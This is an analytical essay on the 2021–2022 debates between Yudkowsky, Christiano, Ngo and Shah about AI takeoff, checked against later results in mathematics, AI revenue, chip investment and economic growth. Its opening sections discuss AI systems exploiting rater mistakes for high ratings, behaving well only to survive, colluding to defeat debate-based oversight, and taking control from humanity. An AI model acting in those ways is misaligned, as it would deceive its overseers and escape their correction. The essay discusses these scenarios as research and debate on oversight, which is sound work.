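Soares argued most clearly that weak AI would be too shallow to help. He admitted that GPT-3 had surprised him, but wrote, "I continue to predict that the shallow stuff won't be enough". He expected AI made of shallow patterns neither to save people nor to kill them, and expected a sharp change before AI could do either. Yudkowsky shared much of this view. On 13 November he doubted that systems trained only on text would learn to do original engineering before another kind of AI ended the world. But his correction of Shah's draft shows that he did not want his case to rest on this view.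 Ngo thought there was a continuous path from memorizing patterns to general intelligence, and Shah expected heuristics to become gradually less shallow. An AI that did good research would refute Soares's objection, but would not settle whether the AI could be trusted.

Yudkowsky and Soares thought nobody knew how to make a strong AI trustworthy. Shah suggested training the AI on cases where it was too weak to do harm and people could judge its answers well. Yudkowsky expected the AI's skill to carry over to more dangerous work, but not its willingness to accept correction. Shah considered this possible but far from certain, and thought the method was neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. Ngo hoped to avoid the problem by having weaker systems do the research.

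In 2021 only Yudkowsky emphasized how hard it would be to judge the research. In September, Ngo correctly guessed that Yudkowsky thought science was harder than theorem-proving partly because people have to judge the results. In November, Shah suggested a debate in which two copies of an AI argue before a human judge, starting with easy questions of fact and working up to what to do next to save the world. Yudkowsky asked what the judge should do when each AI said that the other's plan was murderous. In a follow-up, he added that human raters make systematic mistakes, and that an AI that learned exactly what earns a high rating would learn to exploit those mistakes, which would be a correct reading of its instructions. Shah compared the problem to a student who can get away with plagiarism even when the teacher is cleverer. He thought that further research on debate, inspecting networks and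 deliberately trying to make them fail could probably deal with it.

The objections also support each other less than they seem to. If people can check research reliably, they can use an AI they don't trust, much as they can use a stranger's proof. Without reliable checking, even a well-meaning AI of modest ability may lead them to wrong conclusions by mistake.

Shah also asked how much people could learn from systems they could still control. He thought Yudkowsky's confidence would make sense if the answer was almost nothing. That might be because weak systems lack the core of generality, because they behave well only in order to survive, or because a fast takeoff leaves too little time to study the last safe ones. Yudkowsky replied that early failures do teach people something. He gave the example of the researchers who tried to make great progress on AI in one summer at Dartmouth College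 in the 1950s. They learned that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but they still did not know how to build AGI two years later. The comparison is fair for a single failed summer, though later researchers had several decades of further attempts.

Ngo wrote afterwards that the debate had moved him about 15 percent of the way towards Yudkowsky's position, mostly because of the arguments about how hard coordination would be. He still did not find the ideas about intelligence compelling enough to justify how much Yudkowsky relied on them.

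### The exchange of June 2022

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster. It turned several of his replies to Ngo and Shah into general claims. He wrote that nobody had named a pivotal act weak enough to be safe because none existed. The paper also put much more emphasis on the problem of checking an AI's output than he had in 2021. He argued that people cannot work out the consequences of a superhuman plan by reading it, and that no output could both save the world and be safely checked before use. He also argued that setting AIs against each other would stop working once they were clever enough to cooperate. His standard for trusting an AGI was modest, since he said he would accept one that performed a pivotal task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

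Christiano replied later that month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking control from humanity, and that there might be no clear warning that everyone accepted. But he rejected the idea of a pivotal act. He argued that aligned AI could lower the risk by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise exploit, and that none of these steps had to be decisive alone. If he was right, Yudkowsky was applying the wrong test when he kept asking how a modest AI could save the world by itself.

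Christiano also thought Yudkowsky was assuming that AI would improve itself extremely quickly before it could make superhuman contributions to other fields, including alignment. He saw little reason to expect that order. He also did not see why AI would become a superhuman manipulator before it became a superhuman researcher, since its makers would mainly train it for research and give it research tools. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from experiments on weaker systems, even though they would have to get the first critical attempt right.

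He argued that in almost every field it is much easier to recognize good work than to produce it, and that Yudkowsky was clearly overconfident in denying this for alignment. His argument holds well for the kinds of help Shah had described, because researchers can run a program that is supposed to reproduce a network, or try an input that is supposed to make one misbehave. It holds less well for a claim that a safety method will keep working on an AI far stronger than any that exists, because nobody can test that in advance. People would have to judge the argument for the method, or make AI stronger in small steps and test the method at each one.

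Small steps require time at each level of capability. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* thought progress might well be gradual and predictable up to AGI, then jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupted it. In that case, the hard part for anyone hoping to use AI against misaligned AI would be stopping at a system that could do research by itself but was not yet much more competent than people.

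## Mathematics as a test of how fast AI crosses the human range

The participants gave more definite numbers about mathematics than about almost anything else. Mathematics also has a rough scale of difficulty, from school exams to unsolved problems, so it can be used to measure how long AI takes to cross the human range. The forecasts began on 21 September 2021, when Christiano was pressing Yudkowsky for any prediction about the years before the end of the world.

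### Two forecasts that overlap

Yudkowsky's one general prediction was that the time between an AI first managing a narrow task and passing the best humans at it would "continue to get shorter". Christiano was delighted and asked which domain. In Christiano and colleagues' log, he suggested measuring how long AI takes to go from weak to strong human performance, for example from the top ten thousand chess players to the top ten. He offered to estimate how long AI would take to go from "median high schooler" to medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's best school students. He said programs had taken decades to go from strong amateur to best in the world at chess and Go, and he expected future tasks to take "years rather than decades".

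The two forecasts are nearly the same. If chess took decades and the next task takes four years, the passage has become shorter, as Yudkowsky predicted, and has still taken years, as Christiano predicted. Only an extreme result could distinguish between them. A passage of a few weeks would have counted against Christiano's forecast, and one longer than Go's would have counted against both. The forecasts also cover slightly different intervals, since Yudkowsky's ends when AI is past the best humans and Christiano's ends at strong human performance.

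Yudkowsky immediately saw that he and Christiano could both claim the same historical data as support. He imagined that if someone collected it, he would say the times AI took to cross the human range were shortening as he had predicted, and Christiano would say he expected them to keep shortening along the same trend. The next day he imagined the argument again, with himself protesting "No that is MY trend" and Christiano replying that anyone can follow a trend. Cotra suggested a bet on MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems, or on a basket of such benchmarks, but Yudkowsky would not commit to a bet.

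### The Olympiad bet

They found a real disagreement two months later, in an online comment thread. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised if AI began to solve theorem-proving problems in 2023 and met the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that wins a gold medal, in 2024. Somebody pointed out that the forecasting site Metaculus gave about an 8 percent chance of the challenge being met by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky doubled that chance to "at least 16%".

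Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad at 4 percent. He had competed in 2008 and was relying on memory, so he reviewed ten recent contests and considered how a very impressive theorem prover would do in each. Gold seemed possible in two of the years, tough but possible in four, and unlikely in the other four. He had underestimated how often a contestant could win gold by solving only four of the six problems, so he raised his estimate for gold to 8 percent. He kept the 4 percent estimate for an AI solving the hardest problem on the paper. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* reports that four problems were enough for gold in three of the ten years before the 2025 contest, and that roughly the top 8 percent of contestants receive gold.

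Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in early 2022, after OpenAI announced a program that had solved several American school competition problems and two from the Olympiad. The question was whether an AI built before the contest could win gold under the challenge's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Problem 6 would normally count as the hardest. Problem 3 would replace it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, because he thought those kinds of problem were easier for machines than their position suggested. Yudkowsky gave no probability for an AI solving the hardest problem.

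They scored the bet in bits rather than money. One bit means that an observer who had trusted the two men equally should now give one of them twice the weight of the other. Yudkowsky gave an AI gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so a gold would earn Yudkowsky log₂(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits. By their own probabilities, Christiano expected to gain about 0.04 bits and Yudkowsky about 0.05, so the bet would be a weak test unless an AI won gold.

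Some readers thought doubling the weight was far too strong a response to a question each man had considered for a few hours. Christiano agreed and moved that recommendation to a footnote. But he also wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 percent, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. These changes multiply the odds by 2 and 2.3, which corresponds to about one bit of evidence. He reasoned that a win would suggest progress depended more on social circumstances and engineering effort than on slow, steady scaling.

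He also described the limits of what a win would show. Theorem proving had no trend to extrapolate, had received little investment, and mattered little to the economy. His predictions of smooth progress were about crowded, valuable fields, so they implied almost nothing about theorem proving. He and Yudkowsky had looked for more central disagreements that future events would settle, but had not found any.

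### The medals of 2024 and 2025

In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People had first translated the problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and the systems spent up to three days on some of them. Christiano had estimated about a 20 percent chance of a bronze or silver and had said in advance that neither result would change his views.

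AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five of the human contestants managed. That did not count as the outcome Christiano had given a 4 percent chance, because his rule substituted problem 3 for problem 6 when problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as they were that year. The AI systems did not solve problem 3 or the other combinatorics problem.

A year later, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. There had been some confusion over whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year, since both men had mentioned the end of the year. In a note on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that he had settled on the challenge's own definition when fixing the terms. The gold results met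 both deadlines.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the golds were weak evidence of new ability. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. He rated the five solved problems at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, which is easy to medium by Olympiad standards. He rated the sixth at 50, a level he had given to only two other Olympiad problems since 2000. AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40, and in May 2025 Google had announced that a model had solved one rated 30 from the American national contest. The exam therefore had no problems in the range where the new models could have shown an advance.

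The solutions were also plain. The first problem becomes easy once a contestant sees that one line in the figure must cover a side of a triangle, and Chen's reference solution covers the next step in one sentence. The models took paragraphs of algebra to reach the same point, apparently because they could not picture the figure. Their reliability did impress Epoch AI. The models had one submission each and wrote five proofs in ordinary language without a logical gap.

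This weakens the medal as a sign of sudden progress, but Yudkowsky still earns his bit. The bet was about whether the ability would exist by 2025, and if it existed some months before the contest, he was right a little sooner. The lopsided exam fits Christiano's reason for going up to 8 percent, which was that four contests gave the machines four chances at an easy year. One commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar competition, worked out that an AI might score 35 points out of 42 on the 2015 exam without coming close to solving the sixth problem, which was combinatorics. Five full solutions are worth 35 points, and in 2025 the models missed the sixth problem, which was also combinatorics.

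Christiano had foreseen this case too. If an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, he wrote, he would shift his view in the same direction, but somewhat less.

Both men had put the probability too low. Neither had studied the field, and Yudkowsky won because his estimate was less wrong. A prediction market set up when Christiano published the terms stood at 58 percent until a trader bet it down to 40, and one commenter on the post guessed 30. A forecast of 40 percent would have scored 1.3 bits better than Yudkowsky's and 2.3 bits better than Christiano's.

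### The Riemann hypothesis

In the follow-up log of 22–24 September 2021, Yudkowsky had brought up a much harder target: a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He was looking for events that would help people tell whether the world matched his view or Christiano's. In his view, such a proof could come long before AI had any large effect on the economy. He thought this was not inconsistent with Christiano's view, but did not fit naturally with an account in which profits drive each stage of AI.

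Christiano gave a one in three chance that the hypothesis would be proved before world output grew by 7 percent a year for a sustained period. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90 percent. Yudkowsky would not go that high, because he was mostly confident that the economy would stay ordinary. He gave a 65 percent chance of a proof before the end of the world if AGI was a long way off, and 40 percent if it was due within five years, because people might not get around to that particular problem in so short a time. He also suspected that existing methods might suit the hypothesis unusually well while still being far from AGI.

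Christiano replied that a proof would not surprise him much. He did not know where formal mathematics belonged on the scale of useful things AI could do. His naive guess was "somewhere 'in the middle'", or a bit lower if it resembled board games. Ngo similarly forecast that AI would be superhuman at proving theorems before it was dangerous.

Even after the gold medals, most mathematicians would have expected an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis to take much longer. In July 2025 Daniel Litt, of the University of Toronto, asked whether one was now clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not." He pointed out that Olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years. He thought AI might lack long-term planning, consistency and training data, among other things, but acknowledged that some of these obstacles could soon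 disappear.

A proof found with AI came in November 2026, sixteen months later. World growth was far below a sustained 7 percent, so if the proof counts as automated, this is the event to which Christiano had given one chance in three. Yudkowsky never gave a figure for exactly this event. His 40 to 65 percent is roughly an upper limit on the probability he would have given it, because that figure also includes cases where the world grew quickly before anyone found a proof. His advantage over Christiano is therefore at most one bit, and perhaps only a quarter of a bit.

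### The record of 2026

In mid-May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), published in August, listed this result, ten others from OpenAI, and an unsuccessful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis by Anthropic's Claude. It described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

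On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof for the harder case with no outside force. They relied heavily on AI, as Terence Tao (November 2026) describes in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...".

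"Quantifying the mathocalypse", by the pseudonymous djbinder (December 2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top hundred had been solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, which suggests that AI does not mainly search for counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs.

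Progress on research problems with known answers was just as quick. Epoch AI built the FrontierMath benchmark from hundreds of original problems with help from more than 60 mathematicians. When it launched in November 2024, AI systems solved fewer than 2 percent of them. Eric (2024), in *FrontierMath* on a forum for Lean users, admitted being unable to do any of the sample problems and compared a very high score to beating the top humans at Go. Models reached 94 percent by September 2026. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", wrote that he had predicted 32 percent for the end of that year, and he was more bullish than most.

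| Date | What AI had done | Nearest human standard |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Many American school competition problems and two Olympiad problems, in formal language | Good high-school student |
| July 2024 | Four of six Olympiad problems, taking up to three days | Olympiad silver medalist |
| November 2024 | Under 2 percent of FrontierMath | Well below a research mathematician |
| July 2025 | Five of six Olympiad problems within the time limit | Olympiad gold medalist |
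| May 2026 | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | Research mathematician with a major result |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes with an outside force; 94 percent of FrontierMath | No one had solved the Navier–Stokes problem |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | No one had solved it |
| December 2026 | 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems resolved within six months | More than the whole field in the previous 34 years |

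### How long the crossing took

Christiano proposed measuring how long AI took to go from the level of the median high-school student to that of an Olympiad medalist. This took at least two and a half years, since the program of early 2022 was already better than the median student. Reaching gold took another year. Going from school competitions to the Navier–Stokes problem took a little over four and a half years in all. As Christiano had said, the progress took years rather than decades.

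AI crossed the upper part of the range faster. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture came ten months after the gold medals, and the Navier–Stokes result came less than four months after that. Yudkowsky's cycle took between four and five years if the narrow task is mathematics as a whole, or a few months if it is research on famous problems. Go programs took about four years to get from good amateur level to beating Lee Sedol, while AI took just over two to get from an Olympiad silver medal to the Navier–Stokes result. Yudkowsky's prediction of shorter cycles therefore looks right, though an amateur Go player and a gifted school student are only loosely comparable.

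AI seems to have been about as useful as a capable research mathematician, without being far better, for between a few months and a year and a half, depending on how much help one thinks the models of 2025 could give. This is the important interval for the larger dispute, and it is shorter than Christiano's general picture would suggest but long compared with hours or weeks. Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof also shows that mathematicians were still contributing in November, after AI had begun to solve problems that no one had been able to solve.

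The jump in the number of solved problems may exaggerate how suddenly AI's underlying ability changed. Christiano warned about this effect in 2021, saying that scores on hard problems stay flat for a while and then rise, so one should look at performance across a spectrum of difficulty. Suppose that a group of famous problems each need between 50 and 800 years of expert work, and that the amount of work AI can do on one problem doubles every three months. AI would solve none of them for decades and then all of them within a year, without any break in the trend.

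Part of the increase came from the number of agents. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours make 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent. Litt's comparison between an hour and a half and several years assumed that a single mind had to do the work in sequence. Going from 1.5 hours to one working year of 2,000 hours in sixteen months would take a little over ten doublings, or one every six or seven weeks. Because thousands of agents worked in parallel, each agent need not have improved that much.

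It also matters who made the advances. In Christiano and Yudkowsky's log of November 2021, Christiano said that his view would be in serious trouble if clever insights in uncrowded fields produced big AI applications. He considered theorem proving uncrowded at the time, but it had little economic value, so his view allowed for surprises there. By 2025 the field was crowded. OpenAI, Google and a smaller company, Harmonic, which used formal proofs, all solved the same five Olympiad problems in the same month, which is not what one would expect if a single team had found a secret. The public record also shows no sign of the single large discovery that Shulman had said would win him over to Yudkowsky's side.

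On mathematics, Yudkowsky's forecasts of dates were closer than Christiano's, by one or two bits in total. Christiano's account of how progress happens held up better than his probabilities. Ngo's expectation that AI would master theorem-proving early also held up, but he had expected narrow systems to do it, and the gold medals of 2025 went to language models.

### Why other work may be slower

Mathematics suits AI better than most work does. Because proofs can be checked automatically, a developer can have a model make millions of attempts and reward only those that succeed. The work requires no laboratory, permission or waiting for experiments, which is why 10,000 agents could do it in under four days. Much of what Litt listed as missing in 2025, such as clear rewards and training data, is easier to supply in mathematics than in jobs where people disagree about what counts as good work.

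Famous mathematical challenges also attracted effort. Christiano predicted in 2021 that an honourable mention or a bronze medal at the Olympiad might be enough of a publicity coup for a large laboratory to make a serious attempt at gold. That incentive is far stronger for the Riemann hypothesis and absent for most everyday work tasks. Litt, interviewed in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, expected that AI's abilities might remain very uneven even within mathematics.

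Solved problems are an incomplete measure of mathematics. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) describes theorems and proofs as the countable residue of work whose real product is human understanding. If he is right, AI has passed the best humans at something mathematicians used as a sign of progress, but how long it will take to pass them at explaining mathematics is unknown. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found the same difficulty in the statistics. Submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas of mathematics in under a year, so discovery had probably sped up, but nobody had a good way to measure the value of the extra papers.

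The parts of alignment research that consist of stating and proving theorems could speed up as abruptly as mathematics did. But a proof about an AI system is only as useful as its assumptions, and a proof checker cannot verify that those assumptions describe the system actually built.

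## Predictions about revenue, investment and economic growth

Christiano's view implied far more about products people pay for than about theorem proving, which earned almost nothing. If AI spends years being useful before it becomes overwhelming, companies should earn money from it during those years, and investors should put in more money to earn more. A sudden takeoff could happen without this earlier revenue and investment, because the decisive system could be a prototype that nobody had time to sell.

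Christiano also used economic value to judge what was important. When he and Yudkowsky discussed a surprising Go program, they could always dispute how seriously anyone had tried before. In their log of 14 September, Christiano said that being "worth a lot of $" was the only general test of whether something was a big deal. He would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than was spent on it, but not if the result was worth far less, or ten times as much in a case someone had picked because it worked well. He argued that if the world could end out of nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year should also appear out of nowhere.

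Yudkowsky thought law and habit would block such products. He also pointed out that a seller's income can differ from the value of what it sells. If several companies offered the same coding tool, competition might keep their earnings far below the benefit to programmers, even as the tool improved. He said that caring about GDP still felt "pretty alien" to him.

### Revenue from coding tools

Christiano made his most exact forecast about Codex. He expected its value to be modest compared with the cost of the research, and its revenue to quickly reach under $10 million a year and then double annually. If revenue reached his upper limit of $10 million in 2021, it would be $80 million in 2024, $160 million in 2025 and $320 million in 2026.

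Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He thought he might be persuaded to bet on "literally anything else but that" against Christiano's curve. Christiano wanted to bet on whether revenue would be above or below some figure, since a product that earned nothing would surprise neither of them. They also considered betting on whether income would grow smoothly or in jumps, but did not work out how to measure this. Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated business such as coding or artificial companions.

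Revenue soon exceeded Christiano's curve. GitHub Copilot, the first large product built on Codex, went on general sale in 2022. In July 2024 Microsoft's chief executive said Copilot was already a bigger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. GitHub's revenue at the time of the purchase was reportedly at least $200 million a year, so Copilot alone was earning more than twice the amount on Christiano's curve.

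Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, publicly in May 2025. By early September its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $500 million, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. Anthropic reported annualized revenue of more than $1 billion for Claude Code in November and more than $2.5 billion in February 2026. The February figure is nearly eight times Christiano's limit for 2026 and covers only one of Anthropic's products.

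Yudkowsky would have won a bet that revenue would be higher, though he had not forecast this himself. Whether growth looks smooth depends on which products one counts. Claude Code's revenue doubled about every ten weeks between September and February, which looks like a jump on its own. But Copilot and other assistants had been earning substantial sums for years before it, and each generation did somewhat more of the work than the last. Christiano had expected usefulness to rise smoothly, "with step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something". He had also worried that slow adoption by programmers would hide sudden gains in ability, but they adopted the new tools very quickly.

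Christiano had guessed that AI's impact would take about a year to double, but coding revenue doubled in about a fifth of that time. If AI's usefulness to AI research grew at the same pace, the human-level period would be much shorter than he thought.

Revenue, however, is only a rough measure of how useful AI is. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, predicted that by mid-2025 the best model would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The best score was 74.5 percent. Over 2025, progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was roughly 65 percent as fast as forecast, yet OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast. In a controlled trial by METR, programmers working on open-source projects took longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Later, Anthropic's technical staff told their employer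 that AI made them about twice as fast at coding. Some of the growth in sales came from better tools, and some probably came from customers who bought tools before they gained much from them.

### Investment and the laboratories' income

On 14 September Christiano guessed that the world would eventually invest trillions in AI. He described Google spending hundreds of billions on automating AI research, chipmakers expanding so fast that they bid up the price of their materials, and soaring share prices that helped pay for it. Google was then about 1 percent of the American economy, and he imagined it and its peers reaching 10 to 20 percent. He expected most of the investment to come in hope of future profit, but thought revenue was "probably in the trillions" too. Yudkowsky said the picture sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He asked what Christiano's view ruled out before then,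 so that they could bet on something sooner. He pointed out that Tesla and Bitcoin had soared in value without much effect on housing or steel production.

A week later they tried to agree on numbers without influencing each other, by typing them behind tags that hid the text until clicked. In Christiano and colleagues' log, Yudkowsky said he would start to be surprised if AGI had more money invested in it at the end of the world than a single factory owned by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. He expected Christiano's hidden number to be $10 trillion or something as shocking. Christiano's number was $100 billion for Google to train one model, with much more spent across the industry. Christiano then estimated about $10 trillion for the whole project, including chip factories, data centers and research, though by then he had read Yudkowsky's guess. He added that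 a fast takeoff would be significantly more likely if the true figure were lower.

Yudkowsky then described what would count against his own view. If spending on particular AGI projects passed $50 billion, he thought an outside observer should treat it as weak evidence for Christiano's view. At $10 trillion the evidence would be much stronger, perhaps twenty to one, or more than four bits, compared with one bit for an Olympiad gold medal. In the follow-up log of 22–24 September, he added ordinary, fairly good programmers earning $20 million a year as another sign. He complained that these thresholds could help Christiano but not him, since Christiano's view did not imply a date for reaching them.

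Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, mostly on data centers and their chips. This was roughly 60 percent more than in 2025. Christiano had correctly expected spending in the hundreds of billions, and it had grown over several years without the sudden tenfold jump that would have moved him towards Yudkowsky's view. Spending was still well below trillions of dollars a year, and ordinary programmers were not earning $20 million.

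Whether anyone has passed the $50 billion mark depends on which of Yudkowsky's wordings one uses. On 21 September he spoke of spending on "particular AGI megaprojects", and a day later of money "invested in a model". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a one-gigawatt data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Epoch AI's "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026" estimates that the largest one operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, drew 946 megawatts. At Huang's prices it would cost $47 billion to $57 billion, so a single site is roughly at the threshold, and companies that own several large sites are well past it.

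Individual models cost far less than $50 billion to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. That leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, but $50 billion is more than 300 times as much. Christiano had expected the idea of a single model to become "slightly messed up" and the money to be spread across firms, but he still imagined individual training runs costing far more than this estimate.

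AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, and participants in a forecasting survey for that year had guessed about half the leading AI companies' actual total. Superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, expected $90 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic together for the end of 2026, but Todd (October 2026) counted $100 billion by July. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he would usually defer to superforecasters about the next few years, while Christiano offered to bet against them on machine learning. Their revenue forecast was too low, and Christiano, who had talked of trillions, was at least right about the direction.

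Christiano had also observed in September 2021 that no deep learning laboratory was close to paying for itself. Yudkowsky mentioned a report that DeepMind had earned back a third of Google's investment by improving the cooling of Google's server rooms, and Christiano expressed "considerable skepticism". Five years later, $100 billion was still less than a sixth of what the four largest spenders planned to invest in a year. They could afford this because they already made large profits from advertising, software, online shopping and cloud computing, so their spending is better evidence that they expected AI to become valuable than that it already was.

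### Nvidia's markup

Paul Christiano's view implied that a company in a rich, competitive field should find it hard to stay far ahead. Yudkowsky tested this on 14 September by asking about Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. Christiano thought Google's TPU chips were about as good as Nvidia's or slightly worse, and that Nvidia sold its chips at ten times their cost only because of its lead. Yudkowsky said this sounded like "a pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs".

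Christiano answered that Nvidia's lead had not been worth attacking, because until recently the company had sold few chips for anything except games. He expected competitors to catch up as the market grew, which would shrink Nvidia's markup and make computing cheaper. Nvidia's shares might still do well in a general AI boom, but he predicted that they would fall behind those of other companies exposed to AI. He suggested TSMC for the comparison, though he agreed that it was not very exposed to AI. Yudkowsky noted that TSMC's price also depended on whether China invaded Taiwan. Christiano had already lost one such bet over the previous year, when his other semiconductor shares rose 50 percent and Nvidia rose 70 percent, but he said this only made him like the bet more.

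He was badly wrong. Nvidia's value rose about ninefold, from about $550 billion at the time of the conversation to $5 trillion in October 2025, when it became the first company worth that much. TSMC's value rose about two and a half times over the same period. Nvidia's markup also grew. According to its accounts, it kept 65 percent of its revenue after production costs in the year to January 2022 and 75 percent in the year to January 2025. Its average price therefore went from nearly three times the cost of production to four times.

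Yudkowsky made no prediction about Nvidia, but he had said that readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market. By the same standard, they should count this loss against Christiano's reasoning. Christiano had expected large profits to attract enough competition to erode a leader's advantage within a few years. The profits became enormous, and Google and others built competing chips, but Nvidia kept its advantage. If a leading AI laboratory could keep its lead in the same way, other developers would have fewer slightly weaker systems before a dangerous one appeared.

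In his conversation with Yudkowsky, Shulman made the safer prediction that the use of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates and that buyers would get net economic value from them, though other producers might displace Nvidia. Epoch AI estimated in "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months" (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Yudkowsky had thought such growth plausible on his own view, because people might use huge numbers of chips for entertainment and other things that did little for the rest of the economy.

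### World output

None of this has yet made the world economy grow unusually fast. The International Monetary Fund put world growth at about 3.3 percent in both 2024 and 2025, and in January 2026 it forecast the same for that year. At that rate, output grows about 14 percent in four years, while Christiano's test requires it to double in that time.

Christiano had also proposed a weaker prediction, that the economy would grow 10 percent in a single year before the end of the world. He thought this very likely, though perhaps too late to be useful as a bet. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a year of recovery from a pandemic, which was reasonable, since growth reached about 6 percent in 2021 after the slump of 2020. He said his model did not rule out 10 percent growth, but that if AI clearly caused it, he would accept that Christiano's prediction seemed to be coming true. He expected "business-as-usual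 in GDP until shortly before the world ends", and possibly no change even then.

Growth has been ordinary so far, as Yudkowsky expected, but Christiano's view also predicts ordinary growth at this stage. In the simple model where AI output triples every year, growth hardly changes until about three years before output first doubles within a year. The $100 billion of AI income that Todd counted was less than a tenth of one percent of world output. If that income were all of AI's output and tripled every year, it would take about six and a half years to match the rest of the economy, and most of the effect on growth would come after 2029.

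If AI's income grows much faster than that, the result would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even without a sudden jump. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning roughly $29 billion a year at the end of 2025, so their revenue more than tripled in about seven months. At that rate it would grow about eightfold a year, and output would not have time to double over four years before it doubled in one. Seven months of sales is too short a period to extrapolate that far, but steady and very rapid growth could still make Christiano's forecast about output wrong.

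The size of the AI industry may give an earlier signal than total output. On 21 September Christiano said he expected hardware and software, including the research behind them, to make up 10 to 20 percent of the economy by the time AI took over improving itself. Yudkowsky cared little about total output, but said it would feel more like part of a foom if chip production quadrupled from 2.5 percent of the world economy. The $650 billion that the four companies planned to invest in 2026 was about 0.6 percent of world output.

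### Adoption and Christiano's warning sign

Yudkowsky expected growth to stay ordinary because the economy would refuse most of the help AI could give. He thought it would take little from AIs at the level of chimpanzees, then village idiots, then "weird immigrants", until an AGI started its own economy. Shulman replied by listing industries that could use AI under existing law, including finance, at over a trillion dollars a year in the United States, and restaurants, shops and hotels, at about a trillion. He thought very persuasive chatbots could sell things, entertain people and coach manual workers through unfamiliar jobs, and that this would be enough to more than double output.

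Yudkowsky thought real history would be less cheerful. He expected, for example, that companies would use chatbots to replace customer service that they already hated providing, "with a further drop in quality". He thought translation was the most likely source of a larger effect, but he doubted that good machine translation would raise world output much, because languages are not the only barrier to trade and migration.

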